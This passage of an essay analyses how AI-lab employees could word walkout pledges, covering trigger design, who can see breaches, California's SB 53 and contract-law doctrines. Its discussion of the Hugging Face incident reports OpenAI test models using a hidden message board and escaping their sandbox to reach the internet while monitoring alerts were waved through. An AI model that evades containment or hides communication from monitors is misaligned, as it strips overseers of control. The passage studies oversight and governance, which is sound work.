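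Scott and Triantis suggest being precise about signs that will stay reliable however the future turns out, and vague about those that may not. A pledge could easily do this by being precise about the date a lab published a report, which will mean the same in two years, and vaguer about a score on today's hardest test, whose meaning may change.

Scott and Triantis are fairly confident that two companies negotiating a contract will find a sensible mix of precise and vague terms, because each lawyer represents a single client, whereas a legislature has to reconcile many members. A hundred employees with different fears drafting a pledge are much more like a legislature. They may settle on "reckless" because they can't agree on anything narrower, and they will have the same disagreement again when they have to decide whether to walk out.

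### A hundred people reading the same sentence

If there is no adjudicator, signatories also have to read the trigger alike. Suppose 100 people have promised to stop work if the lab is reckless, and nobody has to stop until 50 of them conclude that it has been. Each decides independently, and says yes with probability *p*. The chance that the pledge fires is the chance of 50 or more yeses:

P = Σ C(100, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 50 to *k* = 100

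Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 100. A normal curve gives nearly the same answer and is easier to check by hand. At *p* = 0.45 we expect 45 yeses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. Getting 50 or more yeses means exceeding 49.5, which is 0.9 standard deviations above the average and happens about 18% of the time. At *p* = 0.55 the same cutoff is 1.1 standard deviations below the average, so the pledge triggers about 87% of the time.

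| Chance that each signatory says yes | Chance that the pledge fires |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3% |
| 45% | 18% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 55% | 87% |
| 60% | 98% |

The lab's conduct could be the same in every row. A reassuring memo that changes the minds of ten of the hundred people could lower the chance that the group triggers the pledge from 87% to 18%. If nobody knows whether *p* is 0.45 or 0.55, the outcome of the pledge is close to a coin toss for both the signatories and the lab.

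Even when the pledge takes effect at *p* = 0.55, around 45 signatories will think it shouldn't have. The text needs to specify whether they must walk out too.

When the trigger is a checkable event, such as a release before the risk report, *p* is close to 0 or 1, and small differences in how people read the words hardly matter. A reasonable-belief test narrows the range of readings less than a checkable event does.

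Real signatories would talk to each other, so their answers wouldn't be independent. If they all copied one respected colleague, the pledge would fire 45% or 55% of the time. If they copied that colleague half the time and otherwise decided alone, it would fire about 32% or 71% of the time. Conversation therefore makes the outcome less sensitive to small shifts in opinion, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever the others follow, and a lab that wanted to prevent a walkout might need to persuade only that person.

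Colleagues can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a comment on the essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a reader says Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level worker there within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. According to the reader, the company then went back to the five but not to the eleven, which could lower the number of yeses but not raise it. The question was fairly specific, so some of the disagreement must have been about the model rather than the wording, and better drafting can't remove that part.

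Vague terms also make it easy for people to choose the reading that suits them, as *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) points out about business contracts. Both sides of a pledge can do this, and they usually prefer the same reading, that the red line has not been crossed, because managers want to carry on and most signatories would rather keep their jobs.

A lab that expects this won't take the threat very seriously. In the earlier example of a $100 million contract, the lab should decline only if it thinks a walkout is more than 25% likely. If it expects 45% of signatories to object, it will put the chance of a walkout at 18% and accept the contract.

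### What a rigid line costs

The most obvious drawback of precise wording is that it can cause false triggers. If a website fault delays a risk report until an hour after the release, a strict rule requires everyone to stop work. Signatories can add a grace period, but they won't think of every innocent explanation.

A red line can also become outdated. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* argues that companies usually deploy an ability first and then everyone argues about definitions, whereas people who propose red lines expect everyone to notice when the ability appears and something to change as a result. Early proposals treated letting an AI act online by itself as an obvious red line, but companies now sell this as a product. Employees who had pledged to quit over it would have had to leave over ordinary software or ignore their pledge.

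The essay's author adds in the comments that each ignored red line weakens later ones. Karl von Wendt, who wrote one of the earlier lists the essay criticises, replies that a red line should describe something people must not do, rather than an event that must not happen. This is good advice for a pledge. "The lab lets a model run without monitoring" will probably stay usable for longer than "a model becomes able to copy itself", because staff can apply it without first agreeing on what the model can do.

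Red lines based on test scores become outdated especially fast. Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 because the model had become too capable for most of the automated tests meant to assess it. A trigger tied to those scores would have stopped giving useful information at about the time signatories needed it. An expiry date on the pledge helps, since signatories would have to reread the list before signing again.

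The other problem with precise wording is that a lab can go right up to the limit without crossing it. Suppose a lab normally spends ten days on safety tests, and each day it skips is worth $4 million. If the trigger is "fewer than five days of testing", the lab can skip five days and gain $20 million without setting off a walkout. Anthropic made a closely related complaint, that a fixed threshold put pressure on the people judging it.

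### Deliberate vagueness

Some signatories might therefore use deliberately vague wording, such as "adequate testing", hoping that the lab will leave a wide margin. Suppose a walkout would cost the lab $100 million and managers believe that each skipped day of testing raises the chance of one by five percentage points. Skipping a day then has an expected cost of $5 million but gains the lab only $4 million, so it runs all ten days of tests, which is clearly a better result than under the five-day rule.

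But this result depends on what managers believe. If they think each skipped day adds only two points, the average cost falls to $2 million a day and the lab does best by skipping all ten days. The vague trigger then does worse than the rule, which would have preserved five days of testing.

In a group that acts only when a majority objects, the risk wouldn't rise this smoothly either. It would stay near zero while most signatories found the lab's conduct acceptable, then jump as the share who objected approached half. So the lab would face something like a sharp line without knowing where it is. Cautious managers would keep away from it, but managers who think they know their staff would guess its location.

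Choi and Triantis make a more sophisticated case for vagueness. When one company agrees to buy another, the contract often lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. The companies could easily use a number instead, such as a 20% fall in revenue, and commentators have urged them to, but most contracts stay vague.

Choi and Triantis think it can be sensible to leave vague the clause that lets a buyer walk away from an acquisition if the business gets worse. Revenue is easy to check, but it is only a rough sign of whether the business has got worse. If the buyer walks away under a vague clause, the seller has to decide whether to pay for a lawsuit. A seller who knows the business is sound is more likely to win, and so has more reason to sue. The cost of going to court therefore helps separate good claims from bad ones.

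Something similar might happen in a pledge, since people who give up their pay to walk out probably mean what they say. But Choi and Triantis's argument depends on a court whose verdict is at least somewhat related to the truth, and a pledge without an adjudicator has no such verdict. Their argument also requires the cost of the dispute to be in proportion to what the parties can win. A signatory bears the whole loss of her job but gets only a tiny share of the benefit of a safer lab, so that cost could discourage people with good reasons as well as those with bad ones.

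A deliberately vague trigger therefore looks weak as the main one. It's more promising as a backstop to a list of rules, where the lab already has reason to believe staff will act on something.

### A number inside a vague clause

Adding a number to a standard can make it look like a rule without making it one. For example, in its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The company would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

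"Better than even" means above 50%, but the clause doesn't name anyone to make the estimate, and two honest forecasters could easily arrive at 45% and 55%. They might also disagree about what success is, since the Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Someone, presumably OpenAI itself, would also have to rule that the competing project was value-aligned. Because the 50% figure is only what a typical trigger "might be", even an agreed estimate of 60% wouldn't clearly oblige OpenAI to stop.

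It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) pointed out that the company's new principles, published that April, don't mention stepping aside for anyone. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious problems "before proceeding further".

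Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company's agreements with two state attorneys general require it to adopt the Charter. In September, the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain what it had done to prepare to keep it. After eight years, outsiders still didn't know how the clause would work.

Signatories who want to use a probability could remove most of the ambiguity by naming the forecasters, the question and the date. For example, the trigger could be that five named forecasters' median answer to a set question is above 50% on 1 January. Anyone could then look up whether the trigger had been met, but its reliability would depend on choosing the five people well.

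OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a similar problem, because some of its terms depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached hadn't changed. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. If so, two companies with excellent lawyers replaced a disputed milestone with a date. A pledge can't rely entirely on dates, because signatories want to respond to something the lab does.

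### Combining rules and standards

Loan agreements show one way to combine precise and vague wording. Scott and Triantis explain that a lender can usually demand all its money back if the borrower misses a payment or breaks a specific promise, such as keeping important assets insured. Many agreements also let the lender do so if it believes in good faith that repayment is in doubt. The list deals with the problems the parties can foresee, and the catch-all deals with a borrower who finds a way around the list. A pledge could copy this:

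> We will stop work if the lab releases a model before publishing its risk report, denies its safety team access to a model, or does anything else that similarly prevents staff from checking a model before release.

A lab that published two empty pages as its risk report would satisfy the first item but probably fall under the catch-all. But courts tend to read a catch-all as covering only things similar to the listed items, and signatories would probably do the same. This draft wouldn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, because that was a failure to contain a model and had little to do with checks before release. The list needs at least one example of each kind of danger that signatories care about.

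Signatories could also start from a standard and add examples:

> We will stop work if the lab tests dangerous models without adequate containment, including but not limited to tests on machines connected to the open internet.

Examples give people something definite to compare a new case with. Even a modest gain in agreement would help a lot. If examples raised the rate at which signatories judged the red line crossed from 55% to 60% in a serious case, and lowered it from 45% to 40% in a harmless one, the chance of a walkout would rise from 87% to 98% in the serious case and fall from 18% to 3% in the harmless one.

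Examples can also narrow a standard unintentionally. Scott and Triantis describe a lease that let a landlord evict a tenant "for good cause" and then listed causes such as unpaid rent and serious damage. An appeals court held that keeping a dog wasn't a good cause, although it broke the lease. Drafters usually guard against this with the phrase "including but not limited to". Employees who don't know that convention may still treat the examples as a complete list, so a plain sentence about the trigger's purpose would also help.

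The most promising combination is probably a rule that only starts a review:

> If the lab starts a training run above 10²⁶ calculations, the adjudicator will decide whether its safeguards are adequate. We will stop work if the adjudicator finds that they are not.

A false alarm now takes some of the adjudicator's time, but nobody loses their job over it, so signatories can set the line low. By the earlier formula, if a missed trigger is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a review is worth starting whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but that matters much less when crossing the line only starts a review.

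"Adequate" is still a standard, but one adjudicator, rather than a hundred signatories, interprets it, so signatories no longer decide individually whether the pledge applies to them. The lab can still avoid a review by staying under 10²⁶. Signatories could address this by adding several simple triggers, such as a failed containment test or a written complaint from five members of the safety team, any of which would send the same question to the adjudicator.

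## Whether employees can see that a line was crossed

A failed containment test can start a review only if a signatory, or someone willing to tell one, knows that the test failed, however precisely the pledge is worded. Possible triggers differ greatly in how many people would see them.

| Who can see it | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|
| The public | The lab deletes a sentence from its published safety framework |
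| All staff | The lab stops giving employees its internal risk report |
| Staff on the project | The lab continues a test after a monitoring alert |
| A few leaders | The lab signs a classified military contract |
| Nobody yet | A model becomes able to do an entry-level researcher's job |

The last row covers abilities that nobody can yet measure reliably. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its researcher-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Better access to documents wouldn't help signatories, because no document contains the answer. They could instead promise to stop work if the lab releases a model without publishing its score on a named test. Anyone can check whether the lab published the score, but this trigger is useful only while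 the test remains informative.

Even when a trigger is precise, it can be hard to see that it has been crossed. Anthropic's first policy required a round of safety tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. Identifying the delay took no judgement, but outsiders learned of it only through that disclosure.

### What staff missed at Google and OpenAI

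Alex Turner had campaigned inside Google for two months against a military contract, and probably few employees were watching more closely. Senior managers had said that Google wouldn't accept an "all lawful use" deal. Turner learned from a group chat on Signal that Google had accepted one, and says the company never announced it internally. A pledge tied to that contract would have depended on somebody leaking the deal. Any deadline counted from the day Google signed would also have started before the people who took the pledge knew about the deal, so it's safer to count from the day the news becomes public.

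OpenAI staff missed the danger before the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, even though some of them had seen parts of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, an internal team noticed in late May that a model was using an improvised message board and that models were reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to a test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found a more serious problem and began fixing it, but the significance of the messages was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for handling incidents. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the models were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

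Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. During those four days, OpenAI's staff could read about the intrusion but didn't know that their own models were responsible.

Suppose signatories had promised to stop work if OpenAI kept testing hacking models after learning that a model had reached the internet without permission. One team knew this in May, so on one reading the lab met the trigger about six weeks before the break-in. On another reading, OpenAI hadn't "learned" it until its leaders understood what had happened. A pledge should therefore specify whose knowledge counts. For example, it could take effect once any employee has reported the problem in writing and the lab has carried on, though the other signatories would still have to hear about the report.

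### What staff can see at Anthropic

Anthropic has given its staff unusually broad access to its Risk Reports. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to share the final reports, unredacted, with all staff who have regular clearance. Five months later, it narrowed this promise in version 3.4 (2026), in force from 8 July. At least 200 employees are now to receive the full reports, and everyone else with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

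Two hundred people is still a lot of witnesses. Anthropic had about 5,600 staff that month, judging by the share who signed "Pacing the Frontier". If 100 signatories were scattered at random through the company, the chance that at least one of them would receive the full report is

1 − (1 − 200/5,600)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

With only 20 signatories, the chance falls to about 52%. But Anthropic chooses the 200, so they won't be a random sample. Safety staff may be more likely both to sign a pledge and to receive the report, which would raise the chance. Managers who knew who had signed could lower it by leaving those people out, which is a good reason to keep the names from the lab.

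The reports can come up to six months apart, and each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so something that happens just after that date could go unreported for about seven months. The main exception is that if Anthropic finds an internal model significantly riskier than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days.

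Labs usually publish a system card describing a new model and its tests, so everyone gets some information when the model is released. Anthropic disclosed in the system cards for two Opus models how hard it had become to rule out the researcher-level threshold. An employee who read them carefully could have noticed this problem before the company rewrote its policy.

Staff can also report a suspected breach anonymously, and can choose to send the report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Since early 2026 they can also ask informally whether something might be a violation. The board hears about reports every quarter, but the policy doesn't commit the lab to telling other employees. A signatory who uses this channel may get the problem fixed, which is better than a walkout, but if the lab doesn't fix it, her fellow signatories may never learn about the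 problem.

### What California law makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What a large developer must disclose | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | Within 30 days of any material change, with reasons |
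| A summary of its risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| A summary of the risks from using its models internally | A state emergency office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| A critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident that could imminently kill or seriously injure someone | A suitable public authority | Within 24 hours of discovery |

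The top two rows help signatories a good deal. A developer that doesn't follow its published framework also risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must normally describe the kind of material it removed and why. The 30-day allowance is a weakness because a lab could work under new rules for a month before outsiders see them. Anthropic makes a stricter promise to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

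The other rows of the table contain little that helps signatories. The California Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state must produce a yearly summary of incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so an employee may not be able to tell whether it includes her own lab.

Many serious incidents don't count as critical safety incidents under SB 53. An incident has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, unless a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face breach, and that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of this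 kind. In the Act itself, that exclusion applies only to deceptive models, so the more likely reason is that nobody was hurt and the damage wasn't catastrophic. Either way, another lab could have a similar breach without telling the state or its own staff.

### Whom employees may tell

California protects all employees from retaliation when they report a breach of the law to the government or a manager. Since SB 53, such breaches have included a large developer's failure to follow its published framework. When an employee reports a danger that involves no breach of the law, SB 53 protects them only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

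It isn't clear which employees SB 53 protects. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Labs often hire contractors to test models, but contractors have no protection, so the people least free to report a breach include some of those most likely to see one.

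The danger must also be catastrophic as the Act defines it. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify. Risks from lawful federal government activity wouldn't qualify either, so an engineer alarmed by a Pentagon contract probably couldn't rely on this protection.

An employee who can show that her report contributed to her dismissal is in a fairly strong position, because the lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a negligible sum for a large lab, so the prospect of her lawsuit is a stronger deterrent.

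Signatories have a reason to choose triggers that are also breaches of the law. If the trigger is "the lab doesn't follow the framework it publishes under SB 53", any employee who sees a breach can safely report it to the state attorney general. The drawback is that this trigger wouldn't cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's more ambitious promises, which are outside their compliance documents.

European rules also do more to inform regulators than employees. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which fills in the details of the AI Act, calls for companies to send safety reports to the EU's AI Office. Williams and Freund note that these reports are broadly similar to Anthropic's Risk Reports. The EU's whistleblowing directive protects whistleblowers and their family members. SB 53 doesn't cover family, and LawAI thinks this could discourage reporting in the Bay Area, where couples often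 both work in AI.

There is no federal equivalent yet. Six senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that May, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to expand it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks bills, the bill would protect employees who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their boss about a dangerous flaw. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

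### The signatory who can't tell the others

These laws protect an employee who takes information to her managers or to the government, but under a pledge she would also need to share it with the other signatories. SB 53 lists the people a covered employee may tell: the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, a retired judge chosen by the signatories as adjudicator, or fellow signatories who hold none of these positions. Reporting to the attorney general doesn't inform her colleagues either, because the report is exempt from public records requests.

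An employee's terms of employment may forbid her to say anything. Sayidali and colleagues cite a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". One OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic now promises not to use such clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. That lets an employee say publicly that she thinks the company is unsafe, but it doesn't clearly let her reveal what was in a redacted report. Telling a colleague without clearance about a classified contract could be a crime.

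She could instead say only that the lab has met a trigger. If the pledge has a single trigger, this reveals the secret, because anyone can look up the trigger. If it has ten, she reveals much less, but she is also asking her colleagues to give up their pay over something she can't explain.

Signatories would feel safer if several people independently reported the same breach. Suppose ten signatories are in a position to see a breach, and each has a 60% chance of reporting a real one and a 5% chance of mistakenly reporting one that hasn't happened. If one report is enough to start a walkout, the chance of a false trigger is about 40%. Requiring three reports cuts that to about 1% and still catches a real breach about 99% of the time.

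But if only three signatories can see the breach, all three have to report it, and the chance of catching it falls to 22%. So this method suits events that a whole project team witnesses and works badly for decisions that a few leaders make in private. Members of a small group are also easier to identify. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially when few people have access to the channel.

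### Public documents, certificates and silence

The simplest remedy is to use only triggers that anyone can check in public documents:

> We will stop work if the lab releases a model without publishing the risk summary that California law requires.

Nobody has to break a confidence to apply a trigger that relies only on what labs publish. The objection is that this information is mostly about released models. The warning signs at OpenAI in May and June concerned tests and training runs, and the public learned of them only in August.

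Signatories could try to bring hidden conduct into the open by asking the lab to certify that it has behaved:

> We will stop work if a quarter ends without a public statement, signed by the chief executive, that the lab has followed its safety framework and that no model has reached the internet without permission.

Anyone can see whether the statement has appeared. A deliberately false one would probably be illegal in California, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An employee who knew the truth could then safely report the lie to the attorney general.

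A chief executive can sign a false statement in good faith. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled incidents didn't know about the message board in early July, so they could honestly have certified that their models weren't using one. SB 53 excuses reasonable mistakes of this kind. The heads of the testing and monitoring teams are closer to the facts, so their signatures would be better evidence, but they would be signing under the threat of a walkout by their own colleagues.

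The last remedy treats a refusal to answer as a trigger:

> We will stop work if the lab doesn't answer the attached yes-or-no questions within ten business days, or answers yes to any of them.

A lab may have decent reasons not to answer. It may be protecting its security, or it may object on principle to being questioned by a group of employees. Suppose signatories think there is a 5% chance that the lab has crossed a line. They expect it to refuse to answer 90% of the time if it has, and 20% of the time if it hasn't. After a refusal, the chance that it has crossed the line is

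(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

By the earlier formula, that is enough for someone who thinks a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false one, but not for someone who thinks the two are equally bad.

Announcing the rule in advance gives an innocent lab a strong reason to answer whenever it can, because it knows that silence will lead to a walkout. If innocent labs then refuse 5% of the time instead of 20%, a refusal raises the chance that the line was crossed to about 49%.

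This doesn't work when the law forbids the lab to answer, because an innocent lab then has to stay silent too. Signatories who worry about classified work should therefore ask about something the lab is free to confirm, which might be only whether it has any classified contracts. They could also have a refusal start a review instead of a walkout, so that a lab with a good reason for its silence can explain it to the adjudicator.

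## How contract law settles disputed trigger events

An adjudicator who hears the lab's explanation has to decide whether it is good enough. Companies and courts have long experience with such decisions, because companies often make promises that take effect only if a certain event happens, and then argue about whether it did.

An employee pledge may not be an enforceable contract, since signatories make their promises to one another and the lab usually promises nothing in return. Even if a judge held that it was one, courts are very reluctant to order people to keep or leave a job, and the damages from one engineer's decision to stay would be hard to calculate. Contract law is useful here mainly because it offers ways to settle disputed triggers that people have tested with a lot of money at stake. Some of these methods depend on a court that can award damages and compel people to hand over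 documents, and signatories have no such court.

### Conditions and the burden of proof

In contract law, a condition precedent is an event that must happen before someone owes a duty. In a pledge, the trigger is the condition and stopping work is the duty, so a signatory who keeps working before the trigger occurs hasn't broken the pledge.

In a 2025 opinion published by Delaware Courts, the state's Supreme Court held that an agreement clearly created a condition by giving a buyer "no right to recover" money unless it sent a written claim by a set date. But judges sometimes forgive a failure to meet a condition. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a buyer that admitted sending its claim without any of the required documents. The court still considered whether the requirement was "a material part of the exchange" before deciding whether the buyer lost its rights. Under a pledge, nobody can forgive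 such a failure unless the text gives the adjudicator that power, so signatories should say which details can be forgiven.

The harder issue is who has to prove that the condition occurred. *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018), an opinion from Delaware's Court of Chancery, put this burden on the company that wanted to exit a deal, which had to show that the facts it relied on were more likely true than not. That standard suits signatories who think false and missed triggers are equally bad, but those who fear a missed trigger more would want the adjudicator to act on weaker evidence.

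Signatories who carry the whole burden will usually lose, because the lab has most of the evidence. Laster preferred to split the burden. The buyer would prove that the target's business had declined badly, and the target would then have to prove that the cause was one the contract excused. Insurance law often works in a similar way, partly because the insured knows more about what happened. A pledge could copy this:

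> If signatories give the adjudicator credible evidence of a breach, the adjudicator will treat the breach as proved unless the lab shows otherwise.

This partly substitutes for a court order, because a lab that withholds its records loses the argument. It doesn't help when signatories have no evidence to start with.

### When someone blocks the condition

Under the prevention doctrine, a party whose own breach materially contributes to the failure of a condition can't rely on that failure to escape its duty. For example, if a company promises a bonus on the condition that a customer pays by March, and then asks the customer to wait until April, it may still owe the bonus.

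The investment firm Kohlberg agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations, for $550 million, but had to complete the purchase only if it got a loan. When the loan never came, Kohlberg said it no longer had to buy the company. *Delaware Court Orders Up Prevention Doctrine to Require Reluctant Buyer to Close* (Salerno, McDonald and Langston, 2021) recounts that the court ordered it to buy DecoPac anyway, because Kohlberg had promised to use reasonable best efforts to get the loan and hadn't done so. Potter Anderson's *Snow Phipps Group v KCAKE Acquisition* adds that the court rejected Kohlberg's argument that this rule, the prevention doctrine, applies only to bad faith.

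A party that blames the other side for its own failure to perform can lose. World Energy tried this argument against Air Products in July and lost, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Rejects Prevention Doctrine Argument in Breach of Contract Analysis* (2026). But courts do take deliberate obstruction seriously. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware court refuses to enforce earn-out condition allegedly frustrated by buyer* describes another 2026 case, in which people were due a payment if a customer paid a company called Delta Data before a deadline. They alleged that Delta Data had acted to stop the customer from paying. The court let their claim proceed because they could reasonably expect Delta Data not to do this.

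A lab could easily block a pledge's trigger. If the trigger is a high score on a test of hacking ability, the lab can stop running the test. But the doctrine wouldn't apply by itself, for two reasons. It covers a party who owes the conditional duty, and under a pledge that is the signatory, who must stop work if the trigger fires. It also normally requires that the party broke a promise, and the lab may never have promised to run the test. Signatories therefore have to write the rule out:

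> If the lab cancels the test or refuses to give the adjudicator the result, we will treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

The original doctrine is also useful. A signatory on the testing team might approve a poor test because a failure would oblige her to walk out. The pledge could say that a result doesn't count if a signatory altered it to avoid the trigger. Her colleagues could ask her whether she had done so, but unlike a court, they couldn't question her under oath.

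### Satisfaction clauses

Some contracts make a duty depend on whether a particular person is satisfied. For example, a customer might agree to pay for a portrait only if she likes it. American courts usually treat this as a matter of taste, so she can refuse a portrait that everyone else admires, as long as she honestly dislikes it. When others can judge the work, as with a boiler, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied.

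It isn't always obvious which test applies. In *Morin v. Baystone* (1983), a General Motors representative rejected the aluminium siding on a factory because its finish didn't look uniform in bright sunlight. The contract gave the owner final approval and mentioned artistic effect. A federal appeals court still applied the reasonableness test, because looks mattered little on an ordinary factory, and the firm that had installed the siding got paid.

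A pledge could use a satisfaction clause to avoid defining "adequate" tests:

> We will stop work if the lab releases a model after its head of safety testing has stated in writing that she is not satisfied with the tests.

Signatories should say whether the dissatisfaction must be reasonable or only honest. If honesty is enough, the written statement settles the matter and the pledge can take effect that day. If the dissatisfaction must also be reasonable, the adjudicator has to review the testing. The honesty test is much faster, but it gives one employee enormous power, and the lab can appoint someone who is easily satisfied. Signatories can't search her emails for a hidden motive, as the other side could in court, so they would be safer also requiring her to give reasons.

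### IBP and Tyson

The "material adverse change" clauses that let a buyer abandon an acquisition are probably the closest business equivalent to a pledge that uses a word like "reckless". Choi and Triantis explained why companies keep the clauses vague, and the cases show how judges have applied them.

On 1 January 2001, the chicken producer Tyson agreed to buy IBP, the largest US beef processor, for $30 a share. Both companies then did badly that winter, and Tyson wanted to get out of the deal. IBP's first-quarter operating earnings, leaving out one-off items, were 64% lower than a year earlier. IBP had also written off $60.4 million at a subsidiary where there had been accounting fraud. The contract allowed Tyson to withdraw if IBP suffered a "material adverse effect", and it contained no exceptions for bad weather or a weak meat market.

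The judge, Leo Strine, ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. His opinion, *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (FindLaw), treats the clause as a "backstop" against unknown events that threaten a company's earning power for years rather than months. Meat earnings rise and fall with the supply of cattle, and Tyson knew this when it signed. Analysts expected IBP to earn at least $1.50 a share in 2001 and about $2.33 or more in 2002, in line with earlier weak periods. But Strine was "confessedly torn". If first-quarter earnings had continued at the same rate all year, IBP would have earned about $200 million, compared with a five-year average of $386 million, and he thought that would have mattered to a reasonable buyer.

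Tyson also claimed that IBP had suffered a material adverse effect only after announcing that it was leaving the deal, and Strine took this as a sign of what Tyson had thought the clause meant. Another part of the agreement required Tyson, before refusing to go ahead with its cash offer, to make a reasonable good-faith judgment that IBP had broken a warranty. A Tyson witness admitted that the company hadn't made one.

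Signatories can copy that requirement. Before anyone walks out, they could record which trigger they think has fired and why, which would make it harder for the lab to say that they wanted to leave anyway and found a reason later. Strine's focus on lasting damage is harder to copy. A sharp drop in earnings can reverse within months, but a lab that releases a dangerous model for a week may do harm that lasts much longer than the release. A pledge's triggers should therefore depend on how long the danger lasts rather than how long the conduct does.

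### Why Akorn succeeded

Buyers kept losing for years afterwards, and many deal lawyers came to believe that courts would never find a material adverse effect, according to Slack and Glasser's *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018). Then, in October 2018, Laster ruled that the German company Fresenius could abandon its purchase of Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. The deal was worth $4.75 billion, and the ruling was believed to be the first such win for a buyer in Delaware, according to Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018).

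The companies had signed in April 2017. Akorn's results fell almost at once, as these comparisons with the same period a year earlier show:

| | Q2 2017 | Q3 2017 | Q4 2017 | All of 2017 | Q1 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −29% | −29% | −34% | −25% | −27% |
| Operating income | −84% | −89% | −292% | −105% | −134% |
| Earnings per share | −96% | −105% | −300% | −113% | −170% |

A fall of more than 100% means a profit became a loss. IBP had one very bad quarter, whereas Akorn's decline had lasted a year after five years of growth. The causes of Akorn's decline also looked permanent. New competitors had entered the market for its three top products, and it had lost an important contract. Analysts cut their 2018 to 2020 earnings forecasts by 63% to 67% for Akorn, but by only 11% to 15% for similar companies.

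Fresenius also had a separate ground. In late 2017 it received anonymous letters alleging that Akorn was breaking drug regulators' rules. The contract gave Fresenius reasonable access to Akorn's staff and records, so it sent in lawyers and technical experts, who found serious problems with the reliability of Akorn's test data. Laster estimated the cost at about $900 million, or 21% of the company's value, roughly midway between the two sides' figures. He admitted relying partly on intuition to decide that this was material, then checked that judgment against how markets treat similar losses. In one study, buyers who claimed a material adverse effect specific to the target and renegotiated got an average price cut of 15%. He warned against treating any percentage as a bright line. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result that December in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018).

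An adjudicator could use much of this method on a word like "adequate". She could compare the lab's safety testing with its testing a year earlier, then with testing at other labs, and consider whether the cause of any decline is likely to persist. Her answer would still involve judgement, but the lab would know in advance what she would examine.

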